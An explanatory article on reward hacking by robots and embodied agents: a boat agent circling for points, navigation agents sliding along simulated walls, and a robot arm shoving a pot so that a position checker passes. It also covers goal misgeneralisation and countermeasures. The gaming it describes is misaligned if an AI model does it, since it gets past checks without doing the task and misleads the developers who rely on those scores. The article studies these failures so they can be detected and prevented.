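# Reward hacking in robots and embodied agents, and why it fails in new physical conditions

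## What reward hacking means for a robot and why new conditions expose it

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the measure used to train a machine but does not achieve what its designers wanted. The term is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Roboticists use this method to teach robots to walk, grasp, fly and navigate buildings. Most of the training takes place in a simulator, which calculates how a virtual copy of the robot would move, and engineers then load the trained program onto the physical robot. The reward may not measure what the designers wanted, or the simulated physics may be inaccurate, and either error can go unnoticed until the robot encounters a floor or a kitchen unlike those in its training.

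OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of reward hacking by an agent without a body. In a boat-racing game, the agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the course, and on average scored 20 percent higher than human players.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. It is usually a neural network, and it runs several times a second or faster. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged research robot whose policy takes in 24 numbers, including each joint's angle and speed, and outputs eight target joint positions. A newer kind of policy, the vision-language-action model, is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation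 with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the move towards such models in work on robot arms.

The reward is the number a robot receives after an action. For the Open Ant, it is how far the body has moved since the last step in the direction the experimenters want, so walking the wrong way makes the reward negative.

A single reward is a poor guide, since a step that gains two centimetres may also tip the robot over. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of training in simulators, use the standard formula for the expected return:

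J = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones, and E is the average over everything that varies by chance, such as where the robot starts. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), J is the success rate.

The same policy can have different expected scores, J(R, P), depending on the reward R and the dynamics P. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state of the robot and its surroundings from the present state and the action.

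Designers seldom have the reward R they would like. Suppose the true objective is for a household robot to set a cup, upright and unbroken, on a marked spot on the kitchen table. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward that matches the true objective exactly is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that sparse rewards are hard to learn from. An untrained robot that drops every cup scores 0 each time and gets no information about which attempt came closest. Experts therefore write denser rewards by trial and error, which might give some points for moving the hand towards the cup and more for lifting it. The computable score that stands in for the true objective is the proxy reward. A success checker, the program that decides whether an attempt counts as a success, can also be a proxy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robot behaviour, notes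 that a run can satisfy a test of the final state exactly and still fail the task.

Researchers train robots in simulators for practical reasons. Wong and colleagues call training on physical robots costly, slow and unsafe, while Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of virtual robots at once. For one experiment, Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours of robot time. A single physical robot would have had to walk nonstop for more than three years to complete the same training.

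### Reward shapes a policy, which need not seek it

During training, the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, run a batch of attempts, work out which actions came before better-than-average returns, and adjust the network to make those actions more likely in similar situations. After many adjustments, the engineers usually freeze the network and copy it to the robot without the program that calculated the reward. That program often could not run on the robot anyway because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, simulated rewards may rely on information, such as exact collisions, that is not accessible on hardware.

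A cup-placing robot in a kitchen normally receives no reward. It repeats what training reinforced. If knocking cups over scored well in the simulator, the robot knocks cups over in the kitchen too, and would continue even if someone deleted the checker that gave those scores.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not by default produce "reward optimizers", which Turner defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a machine for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the tendencies that led to it, mostly those to recognise rubbish, grasp it and put it away. The presses have not strengthened any plan to get hold of the button. On this view, selecting for high reward is just as much selecting for anything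 that regularly accompanied reward in training.

A robot can discover a reward hack by luck. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a simulated arm earned reward for reaching a target, but its workspace also contained a region where it could tamper with the reward, as if by holding down a button. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal this hack, but TD3, a standard algorithm, learned it consistently once the target happened to fall inside the region during an episode. The arm did not need a prior goal of getting reward. One lucky episode was enough because the algorithm then made the same movement more likely.

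Turner's essay covers only model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm does not plan with a predictive model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, describes the writer Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In a follow-up, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdrew one supporting argument. His reason was that language models already know the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may already produce reward-directed reasoning that training could strengthen. The concession plausibly applies to vision-language-action models, which also start from pretraining. However, the forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* reports no observed case, to its author's knowledge,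 of a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

Some robots still learn from a reward after deployment. The Open Ant can learn to walk on a real floor, without a simulator. An overhead webcam tracks a marker on its body, a computer converts the movement into reward, and in the experiments the robot learned to walk competently within about an hour. Lupu and colleagues call this run-time learning, as opposed to what engineers settle at design time. A robot that learns at run time from a flawed reward could start exploiting the flaw long after its makers last tested the robot.

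Planning robots also use a reward while they work. A planner uses a model to predict the outcomes of many candidate action sequences, scores each prediction with the reward, and carries out the highest-scoring sequence. An error in the reward therefore directly affects which actions the robot chooses. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that differences between the simulated reward and the one available on hardware are particularly troublesome for such controllers.

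### Four ways to fail with a cup

Suppose the checker tests only whether the cup's centre lies within two centimetres of the mark. A policy that passes by swatting the cup so that it topples and slides onto the mark is reward hacking. This can happen even if the simulated physics is perfect, and the checker would pass the same swat on a real table. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent flipped the red brick over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue one.

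A policy can exploit errors in a simulator even when the checker has no flaw. For example, a checker might require an upright, unbroken cup, while a simulator error makes a fingertip stick to any surface it presses hard enough. The policy can then carry the cup on one finger and set it down properly. This completes the task in the simulator, but in a real kitchen the cup would fall to the floor. Lupu and colleagues encountered this kind of failure in early work, when policies earned high reward by rapidly jittering the simulated robot's feet, a movement the physical robot could not reproduce.

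The robot may still learn the wrong goal even when the score and physics are both correct. If the mark was on a red placemat on every practice table, carrying cups to red placemats would have earned full reward. On a new table with the mark on bare wood and a red placemat at the far end, a robot that learned this goal would set the cup down gently and upright on the placemat. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The robot acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The usual demonstration is an agent in a coin-collecting game.

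Plain incompetence is a more familiar kind of failure than reward hacking. For example, a robot that practised only with dry glasses may pick the right glass and head for the right mark, but drop the glass because it is wet. Researchers call conditions that differ from those in training out-of-distribution, and a policy can lose its skill in them without having exploited its reward.

New conditions expose these failures in different ways. The swat failed from the start, and anyone watching the simulated cup could have seen it. People often notice it on hardware because they look at the cup there as well as the score. The one-finger grip and the placemat habit did achieve the objective in training, so even an accurate record of results would list them as successes. A suspicious viewer might still notice the grip, but the placemat habit looks exactly like the right behaviour until someone moves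 the mat.

One failed attempt rarely shows why a robot failed. A robot that puts a cup on the wrong mat may have learned to choose red mats, or its camera may have failed to detect the target in unfamiliar light. Experimenters have to change the mat and the light separately to find out which.

Authors also differ on what counts as reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward, so they count exploiting simulator bugs as specification gaming, a term many writers use interchangeably with reward hacking. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace the fault to false assumptions about the physics, and add that designers of real systems make false assumptions too. Lupu and colleagues present the jittering feet as a limitation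 of transfer from simulator to robot, but they include reward engineering among the workarounds. Both descriptions fit, since either a penalty on jitter or more accurate contact physics could have blocked the exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking by poor performance on the true reward.

The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous in ways that matter for robots that take instructions. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploiting a flawed training reward from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task stated to the model. Diagnosing reward exploitation requires knowing the policy, the reward it trained on and the reward its developers wanted, while task gaming is visible in the behaviour alone. A robot that is told to "clear the table" and sweeps the plates into a drawer is gaming the task,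 whether or not any reward encouraged it.

### Splitting the gap in two

Developers see the proxy score in simulation at the end of training. The household gets the true score on hardware. Adding and subtracting the true score in simulation splits the difference between them:

J(proxy, simulation) − J(true, hardware)
= (J(proxy, simulation) − J(true, simulation))
+ (J(true, simulation) − J(true, hardware))

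The identity holds for every policy, provided all the scores are on one scale. The proxy part, on the second line, compares two rewards in the same simulated world and measures how far the proxy overstates what the policy achieves. The transfer part, on the third line, compares the policy's scores on the true reward in two different worlds. Wong and colleagues likewise define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute value of this difference the performance gap, and use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments themselves.

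The numbers in the following example are invented. Policy A picks up the cup and places it on the mark, while policy B knocks it there.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's score in simulation | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| True score in simulation | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| True score on hardware | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Proxy part of the gap | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Transfer part of the gap | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Whole gap | 0.15 | 0.85 |

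Training compares policies on the checker's score, so it picks B. Of B's 0.85 gap, 0.65 comes from the proxy and 0.20 from the move to hardware. An engineer who knew only the 0.95 and the 0.10 might well blame the simulator and spend months measuring friction, but a perfect simulator would only reveal that B's true success rate is 10 percent. If the checker had scored the true objective, training would have picked A in the same imperfect simulator, and A succeeds in 65 percent of attempts on the real table.

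Training selects B because the search keeps whichever policy has the highest proxy score, and a policy can get that score either by doing the task well or by behaving in ways that the proxy overrates. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The search also favors policies that score well because the simulated physics is too forgiving, and that performance may not carry over to a physical robot. When Lupu and colleagues moved ten of their simulated policies to the physical Open Ant, all ten walked in the right direction, but the one that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the robot.

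A large transfer part doesn't identify the cause, because simulator exploitation, goal misgeneralisation and incompetence can all contribute to it. The same total might also split differently if the intermediate score were the checker's score on hardware instead of the true score in simulation.

A harder problem is that the true score is usually missing in simulation, for the same reason designers used a proxy. Somebody has to watch recordings of the simulated attempts and judge them. *No Free Checker* suggests scoring the attempts a second time with a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against. A policy that has really improved should pass both scorings, while one that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier should fail the panel. Running the original checker on the physical robot is no substitute, because a cup swatted onto the mark would pass there too, making transfer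 from simulation look excellent.

### What a body adds

Robots act on the world through contact, which is one of the things simulators get wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that real materials deform under pressure, that friction changes with speed, and that two surfaces can stick, slip and separate in quick succession. To save computing time, simulators replace this behavior with simple substitutes, such as single contact points or springs, which can produce forces and grasps that would not occur in reality. The choice of substitute affects accuracy, and in one comparison that Wong and colleagues cite, the error in an object's simulated position and orientation was almost three times as large with one contact engine as with another. In an assembly task, adding noise and interpolation to the simulated actuation raised success on the real robot from 0 to 50 percent.

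Even with better contact physics, a simulator would leave out many effects. Battery voltage drops under load, motors heat up, and some processes, such as turbulent airflow, are so sensitive to their starting conditions that even a perfect model could not reproduce them. The robot also changes with use. While learning to walk, the Open Ant wore holes in its feet and broke a leg during one experiment. Its steps also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction.

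A simulator can reset the scene after a fall, but on hardware somebody has to pick the robot up and may have to print a new leg. Lupu and colleagues gave the Open Ant joint limits that keep it from hitting itself, and oversized motors, because random exploration alone can damage a robot. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies that score well by exploiting simulator errors can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. In the cup example, the swat does no damage in training but breaks glasses in a kitchen.

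Domain randomisation is one of the most widely used ways to handle physics that nobody can model exactly. The policy trains in many simulated worlds that differ in properties such as mass, friction, delay, lighting and sensor noise. Training maximises the average of J(proxy, P) over the different P, in the hope that a policy that works in all of these worlds will also work in the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues link the method to dexterous robot hands, walking quadrupeds and champion-level drone racing. Lupu and colleagues describe it as a workaround for simulator exploits. This makes sense because a trick that depends on one exact friction value fails in most of the other worlds.

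Randomising the physics in simulation does not change the reward. If a checker accepts a toppled cup in one simulated kitchen, it accepts one in all of them, and the trained policy may learn to knock cups over more reliably, on wet tables as well as dry ones.

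## Navigation agents that slid along simulated walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an early measurement of simulator exploitation on a physical robot, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine trained navigation agents in a real room and in a simulation built from a scan of it. Nearly all of the agents reached their goals in the simulation, but their success in the real room varied widely. The researchers traced much of the mismatch to a simulator setting that let agents slide along walls.

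### The task, the simulator and the robot

In point-goal navigation, an agent starts in a building it has never seen and has to reach a spot given as a distance and a direction. It receives camera images and its own position and heading. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. An attempt succeeds if the agent uses the stop action within 20 centimetres of the goal. Kadian and colleagues allowed 200 actions and 40 collisions per attempt.

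The agents trained in Habitat, a fast simulator that renders 3D scans of real buildings. Habitat moves the agent over a navigation mesh, a map of the floor areas where a cylinder the size of the robot would fit, and does not calculate forces on the agent's body.

The physical robot was a LoCoBot, a wheeled machine about 60 centimetres tall. The team replaced its arm with a laser scanner, which located the robot with an average error of about 7 centimetres. The robot's own wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres, too much to judge whether it had stopped at the goal.

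### How a collision became a shortcut

Suppose an agent touching a straight wall tries to move 25 centimetres forward, into the wall at 45 degrees. Habitat computes the target point, which lies outside the navigation mesh, and projects it back onto the mesh. The agent ends up about 18 centimetres further along the wall. A LoCoBot that tried the same move would hit the wall, and its bump sensor would stop it. Kadian and colleagues note that many simulators and game engines let agents slide like this because it gives human players smooth control.

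Training can reward the slide. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, give a reward that is typical of such training:

r = 10·S − Δ − 0.01

S is 1 if the agent has just stopped at the goal and 0 otherwise, and Δ is the change in the walking distance left to the goal, in metres. A slide that brings the agent 18 centimetres closer gives a reward of 0.17, while pushing against a wall that blocks the agent gives a reward of −0.01. The formula doesn't penalise contact itself, so an agent can learn to steer into walls that run roughly towards the goal.

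The slide also distorted the usual measure of efficiency, success weighted by path length (SPL). For one attempt it is

SPL = S · l / max(p, l)

where l is the length of the shortest walkable route and p is the length of the path the agent took. Habitat calculated p by adding up the straight-line distances between the agent's positions before and after each action. When a slide took the agent round a corner, that straight line ran through the wall. The recorded path could then be shorter than any walkable route. If the shortest route is 5 metres and an agent walks 5.4, it should score 0.93, but if its slides cut 0.4 metres off the recorded path, it scores 1.

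*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists other weaknesses of SPL. Turning on the spot adds nothing to the path length p, and an agent that stops just outside the goal radius scores 0, the same as one that never moved.

Within the two-part gap described earlier, sliding is mostly a transfer problem, because the agent does reach the goal in simulation. Undercounting the path length adds a smaller proxy error.

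### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

The test room measured 6.5 by 10 metres. Kadian and colleagues set up cardboard obstacles in three layouts of increasing difficulty, scanned each layout, and marked out five routes in each. Nine agents ran every route three times on the robot and three times in the scanned copy, for 405 runs in each setting. The real runs took about 40 hours.

To compare the two sets of scores, the authors introduced the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, then

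SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²)

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that scores on the robot rise almost linearly with scores in simulation, while a value near 0 means that simulated scores don't predict real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a low value is a problem even if the agents perform well in reality, because developers who change an agent can't tell whether they have improved it without testing it on the robot.

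Simulated scores can be inaccurate even when the coefficient is high. A simulator that added 30 points to every agent's success rate would still have an SRCC of 1. Similarly, the robot-arm simulations in *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) picked the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, although their success rates were off by 31 points on average. That is good enough for choosing a policy, but not for deciding whether it is safe to deploy.

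Kadian and colleagues first used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a public competition held entirely in simulation. The SRCC was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. The figure for success was low partly because all but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, which left very little difference between them to correlate with real-world results.

The researchers then searched for better test settings. They switched sliding on or off and varied the actuation noise, the random error in the robot's movements, from zero to full strength in steps of a tenth. They used the same agents and the same robot results throughout. The best combination was no sliding and no noise, which raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. The challenge settings already had no noise, so the whole improvement came from switching sliding off. The number of agent pairs that simulation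 ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from nine to five, out of 36.

These final figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the same nine agents in the same room were used both to choose the settings and to calculate the correlation. A new set of agents might not fit as well. The result also depended on a good scan. Deleting 5 percent of the triangles in the 3D model lowered the SRCC by 23 percent.

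### Did the sliding agents fail on the robot?

Kadian and colleagues' results do not support their claim that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The table gives each agent's average SPL on the robot.

| Sensor | Trained without sliding, half noise | Trained without sliding, full noise | Trained with sliding, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
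| Depth estimated from colour images | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. The difference comes entirely from the colour-camera agents. In the other two rows, the agent trained with sliding scored between the two trained without it. Every agent trained with sliding also trained without noise, so no two agents differ only in sliding, and the experiment can't show whether training with sliding helped or hurt performance on the robot.

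It is better evidence that the scores were misleading. In the scanned room, the three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.77 with sliding on and 0.57 with it off. On the robot, they averaged 0.61.

The cardboard room may also have been too easy to expose the problem. Kadian and colleagues ran the same agents in simulated homes and offices full of furniture. When they switched sliding off there, average SPL fell from 0.61 to 0.34 for the agents trained with sliding and from 0.63 to 0.46 for those trained without it. This suggests that the agents trained with sliding did depend on it more, but nobody ran the robot in those buildings.

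Monaci and colleagues later made the missing like-for-like comparison, though only in simulation. Their agents had to find the place shown in a photograph. Some used a large vision network already trained to compare images, and others used a small network trained only on the navigation reward. The figures are success rates in tests without sliding.

| Vision network | Trained without sliding | Trained with sliding | Trained with sliding, then further without |
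|---|---|---|---|
| Large, pretrained | 81.7% | 59.5% | 79.6% |
| Small, from scratch | 31.7% | 54.6% | 65.7% |

Training with sliding hurt the first kind of agent and helped the second. The paper's explanation is that a beginner that cannot slide keeps getting stuck, so it seldom gets close enough to the goal to learn what it looks like, and sliding helps it get there. But the habit has a drawback, since most failures among the agents trained with sliding came from running out of time while stuck against something far from the goal. The small network's 54.6 percent is also far below the 83.6 percent it scored when the test allowed sliding.

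### Sliding in later benchmarks

The organisers of the 2020 Habitat Challenge disabled sliding, citing the work of Kadian and colleagues as the reason. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2020) also disabled it in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*. The pandemic kept them from testing on a robot, so they used a second, noisier simulator instead.

Monaci and colleagues found in 2025 that Habitat still allowed sliding by default. Most of the research code they examined turned sliding off, but one recent system with impressive results left it on, and they attribute most of that system's success to sliding.

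Among benchmarks in which agents follow written directions, such as "go downstairs and stop by the kitchen table", R2R-CE allows sliding and RxR-CE forbids it, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022). In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), Pham, Luong and Le tested six published agents on R2R-CE with and without sliding. Without sliding, their success rates fell by between 11.7 and 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav ranked first with sliding, at 67.5 percent, but third without it, at 31.4 percent. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state which setting they used.

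With sliding on, between 38.5 and 56.8 percent of even the successful runs included at least one collision. Some researchers detect collisions by checking whether the agent failed to move, but this method misses most collisions because a sliding agent still moves. Pham and colleagues also built a guard that blocks a forward step if the depth camera shows an obstacle or if the same step has already failed. Without retraining, the guard recovered between 49 and 81 percent of the success that five of the agents had lost. They have not tried it on a physical robot.

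### Recent comparisons with real navigation

Sliding is only one way that simulated navigation is too easy. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved agents from Habitat to a more physically realistic simulator, where robots with legs or wheels can fall over and get stuck. The agents' success rate fell by about a third. Both environments were simulated, so the result does not show how the agents would perform on physical robots.

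Two recent projects used real robots. In *EmbodiedSplat*, Chhablani, Ye and colleagues (2025) scanned university rooms with an iPhone, trained agents further in the scans, and then tested them in the real rooms. They report an SRCC between 0.87 and 0.97. Their agents ranged from untuned to specially trained for the room, which may have raised the SRCC, since large differences between agents are easier to predict than small ones.

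Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (*Physical AI for Intralogistics*, 2026) tested a warehouse robot in a real facility and in a detailed virtual copy. In their simulated benchmark, a collision counts as a failure and ends the attempt, so an agent gains nothing by sliding. Training in the virtual copy, with extra images that a generative model had made to look realistic, raised the success rate in the real facility from 65.3 to 91.7 percent. The company's conventional navigation software had a success rate 8.3 points higher.

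### Choosing among policies with equal simulated scores

In the original study, simulated success rates were so close to 100 percent that they could not be used to choose an agent. Developers often have this problem even without a simulator exploit. During a long training run, the reward usually climbs, levels off and then fluctuates, leaving hundreds of saved versions of the policy with similar scores. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, say that developers usually pick one by trial and error on the robot.

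Khor and Weng propose ranking the versions by a pessimistic estimate instead of the average simulated reward. The simulator shows how often a policy visits each state s, a distribution they call q. The real robot will visit the states in somewhat different proportions, ρ. If ψ(s) is the reward in state s, the estimate is

minimum over ρ of Σ ρ(s)ψ(s), with the divergence of ρ from q at most k

The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and k is the size of the difference the developer wants to guard against. A policy ranks highly if it would still earn a good reward after an unfavourable shift of that size.

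They tried this on 13 versions of a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, which had to step in place. They compared each predicted ranking with the real one using a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is exact reversal. The training reward correlated negatively with the real ranking. The correlation for fresh tests in simulation stayed below 0.25, and the pessimistic estimate reached 0.55 at the best value of k.

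A developer would not know that best value in advance, because finding it required the robot results. Khor and Weng also try to prove that their ranking is never less reliable than the plain simulated average, but one step wrongly assumes that lowering the upper limit on the error lowers the error itself. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments, which cover one robot and a handful of policies.

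Some real trials still seem unavoidable. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials of robot arms with a few real ones, which keep the performance estimate reliable when the simulator is biased.

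## A robot arm that pushed the pot instead of moving the can

The wall-sliding agents mainly exploited inaccurate physics. In a more recent case, the main fault was in the success checker. In *Prism-GRPO*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-armed robot to lift a can and place it beside a cooking pot. The checker tested only the objects' final positions, so some policies learned to pass by pushing the pot over to the can.

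### How a mistake became a strategy

Move Can Pot is a task in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The benchmark varies the clutter, lighting, table height and wording of the instruction. The pot stands near the centre of the table, with the can to one side. An attempt passes if the can finishes upright, out of the gripper and in a target region beside the pot, so the robot can also pass by moving the pot to the can.

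The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model already trained to copy demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning. The robot should use its left arm when the can is on the left, but in some of these scenes the policy repeated a pickup movement it had learned for the right arm, and the arm hit the pot on the way. The simulated collision could throw the pot unrealistically far. If the pot came to rest next to the can, the attempt passed, and training made the same movement more likely.

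Like the swatted cup, the shove exploits a flaw in the checker, but the exaggerated collision also made it easier to bring off.

### Why a pass-or-fail reward treats both alike

Deng and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with other attempts at the same scene. They ran the policy eight times from each starting arrangement. If Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, its advantage is

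Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The older method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) usually uses a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group average instead.

For example, in a group of four attempts, one might lift the can into place, one might push the pot to the can, one might drop the can, and one might hit the pot without getting it to the can. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training encourages the lift and the push equally.

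If all four attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group teaches the policy nothing, even if two of the attempts were shoves, and the training program discards it. Groups in which every attempt fails meet the same end. For a policy with success rate p and groups of G attempts, the chance of a useful group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts per group and a success rate of 10 or 90 percent, the chance that a group is useful is 0.57, so the robot needs about 1.76 times as many attempts per useful group as it would if every group were useful. Reducing this waste was the main purpose of the research.

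RL-ZVP, a method first developed for language models, also uses the discarded groups. When every attempt passes, it gives each action a small positive advantage, which is larger where the policy had higher entropy, meaning it was less certain what to do. When every attempt fails, the advantages are negative, and most negative where the policy was most certain. RL-ZVP therefore reinforces a shove in an all-pass group, whereas ordinary GRPO would ignore it.

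### Large differences between training runs

Deng and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds, which control the randomness in a run. They counted a shove whenever a successful attempt moved the pot by at least 10 centimetres.

| Method | Lowest shove rate | Highest shove rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| Prism-GRPO, with a quality term | 0.6% | 1.3% |

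The three methods were almost identical in their best runs. But with the same reward and starting policy, one RL-ZVP run came out at 0.6 percent and another at 20 percent. A team that trained only once and got the 0.6 percent run would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Five runs are too few to say how often such bad runs occur, but they suggest that the quality term helped mainly by preventing them.

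RL-ZVP had a higher success rate under the checker than Prism-GRPO on this task, so a developer who chose a method by that rate would have picked the one most prone to shoving the pot.

### A small bonus for clean movement

Prism-GRPO adds a quality score to the reward:

reward = success + 0.2 × quality

quality = max(0, 1 − I/6)

Here, I is the impulse, in newton-seconds, of the hardest contact between the robot and anything other than the can. Deng and colleagues chose the value 6 by looking at collisions in 256 scenes before reinforcement learning began.

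Quality lies between 0 and 1, so with a weight of 0.2, a success earns between 1 and 1.2 and a failure between 0 and 0.2. Any success scores higher than any failure, so a robot cannot beat a successful attempt by standing still and touching nothing. The same holds for any weight below 1. On this task, weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 matched the pass-or-fail method's best contact-adjusted success with 41 to 48 percent fewer attempts. A weight of 1, which lets a perfectly clean failure tie with a rough success, needed only 3 percent fewer attempts, and a weight of 2 never matched that success.

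The researchers also changed the advantage formula. They subtract the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward but do not divide by the standard deviation, because when every attempt in a group passes, dividing would magnify small differences in quality. The table applies the new formula to the group of four, with a quality of 1 for attempts that touch only the can and 0 for those that hit the pot hard.

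| Attempt | Pass-or-fail advantage | Reward with quality | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the can into place | +1 | 1.2 | +0.80 |
| Shoves the pot to the can | +1 | 1.0 | +0.53 |
| Drops the can | −1 | 0.2 | −0.53 |
| Hits the pot and fails | −1 | 0 | −0.80 |

The shove still has a positive advantage because every success ranks above every failure, so training encourages it, though less than the lift. In a group of two lifts and two shoves, the lifts would get +0.13 and the shoves −0.13. By the same arithmetic, a lone shove in a group of eight gets a negative advantage only if at least six of the other seven attempts are clean lifts.

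The ranking of failures probably also contributes to the low shove rates. An arm that hits the pot and fails now scores below one that fails without touching it, so training can discourage swinging into the pot even in scenes where the policy has not yet succeeded.

The engineers could instead have rewritten the checker to require that the pot stay put, which would close this loophole directly, but only after someone noticed it. They can use the contact score without knowing about the shortcut, although they still have to specify which object the robot may touch. The score might also miss a gentle shove, since an attempt in which no single contact exceeded 0.6 newton-seconds would earn 1.18 out of a possible 1.2. Replacing the checker with a network that evaluates camera images might not solve the problem either, since *CriticHack* (2026) reports that such networks can reward robots for acting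 on the wrong object.

### Twenty-five trials on a real arm

Deng and colleagues then tested one policy from each method on a physical Piper arm, without further training. For each method, they considered the saved policies that passed about 65 percent of simulated attempts and chose the one that shoved most often in simulation. The can always started to the left of the pot, the side where the shoves had occurred in simulation. These choices made the experiment a stress test for shoving, so its results do not estimate how the methods would perform in ordinary use.

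| Method | Clean successes | Shoves | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pass-or-fail reward | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| RL-ZVP | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Prism-GRPO | 6 | 0 | 19 |

The real pot moved much less than the simulated one when the arm struck it. Deng and colleagues attribute this to real contact dynamics and to a safety limit on the arm. The limit capped each joint's rotation at 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, per control step, and slowed the other joints in proportion. A slower arm hits less hard, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from errors in the simulated physics.

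The researchers also counted shoves differently on hardware. In simulation, a shove had to pass the checker and move the pot at least 10 centimetres. For the hardware test, they describe a policy that "attempts to move the pot toward the stationary can", so a trial could count even if the pot barely moved. RL-ZVP's 5 shoves in 25 hardware trials equal its worst simulated rate of 20 percent, but the two rates use different criteria.

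Twenty-five trials per policy are too few to settle much. For 5 shoves against 0, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.05. The single shove under the pass-or-fail reward is no evidence of a difference from the policy that never shoved. A policy that shoved in 11 percent of trials would still have about a one in twenty chance of no shoves in 25 trials. Deng and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from 6 clean successes against 4. The robot tests also used only one policy per method, even though seeds differed so much in simulation, and more trials with the same three policies would not fix that.

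The RL-ZVP result shows that a physical arm can reproduce a shortcut learned in simulation. The arm pushed the real pot even though the pot no longer moved far enough for the trick to work reliably.

### When pushing is a legitimate solution

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had already reported an unplanned push in the same task, which they saw as a more efficient solution rather than a fault. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the policy instead pushed the can across the table to the pot. The researchers named this "pushcut", for push-driven shortcut. A similar push appeared in a task that required placing one object to the right of another.

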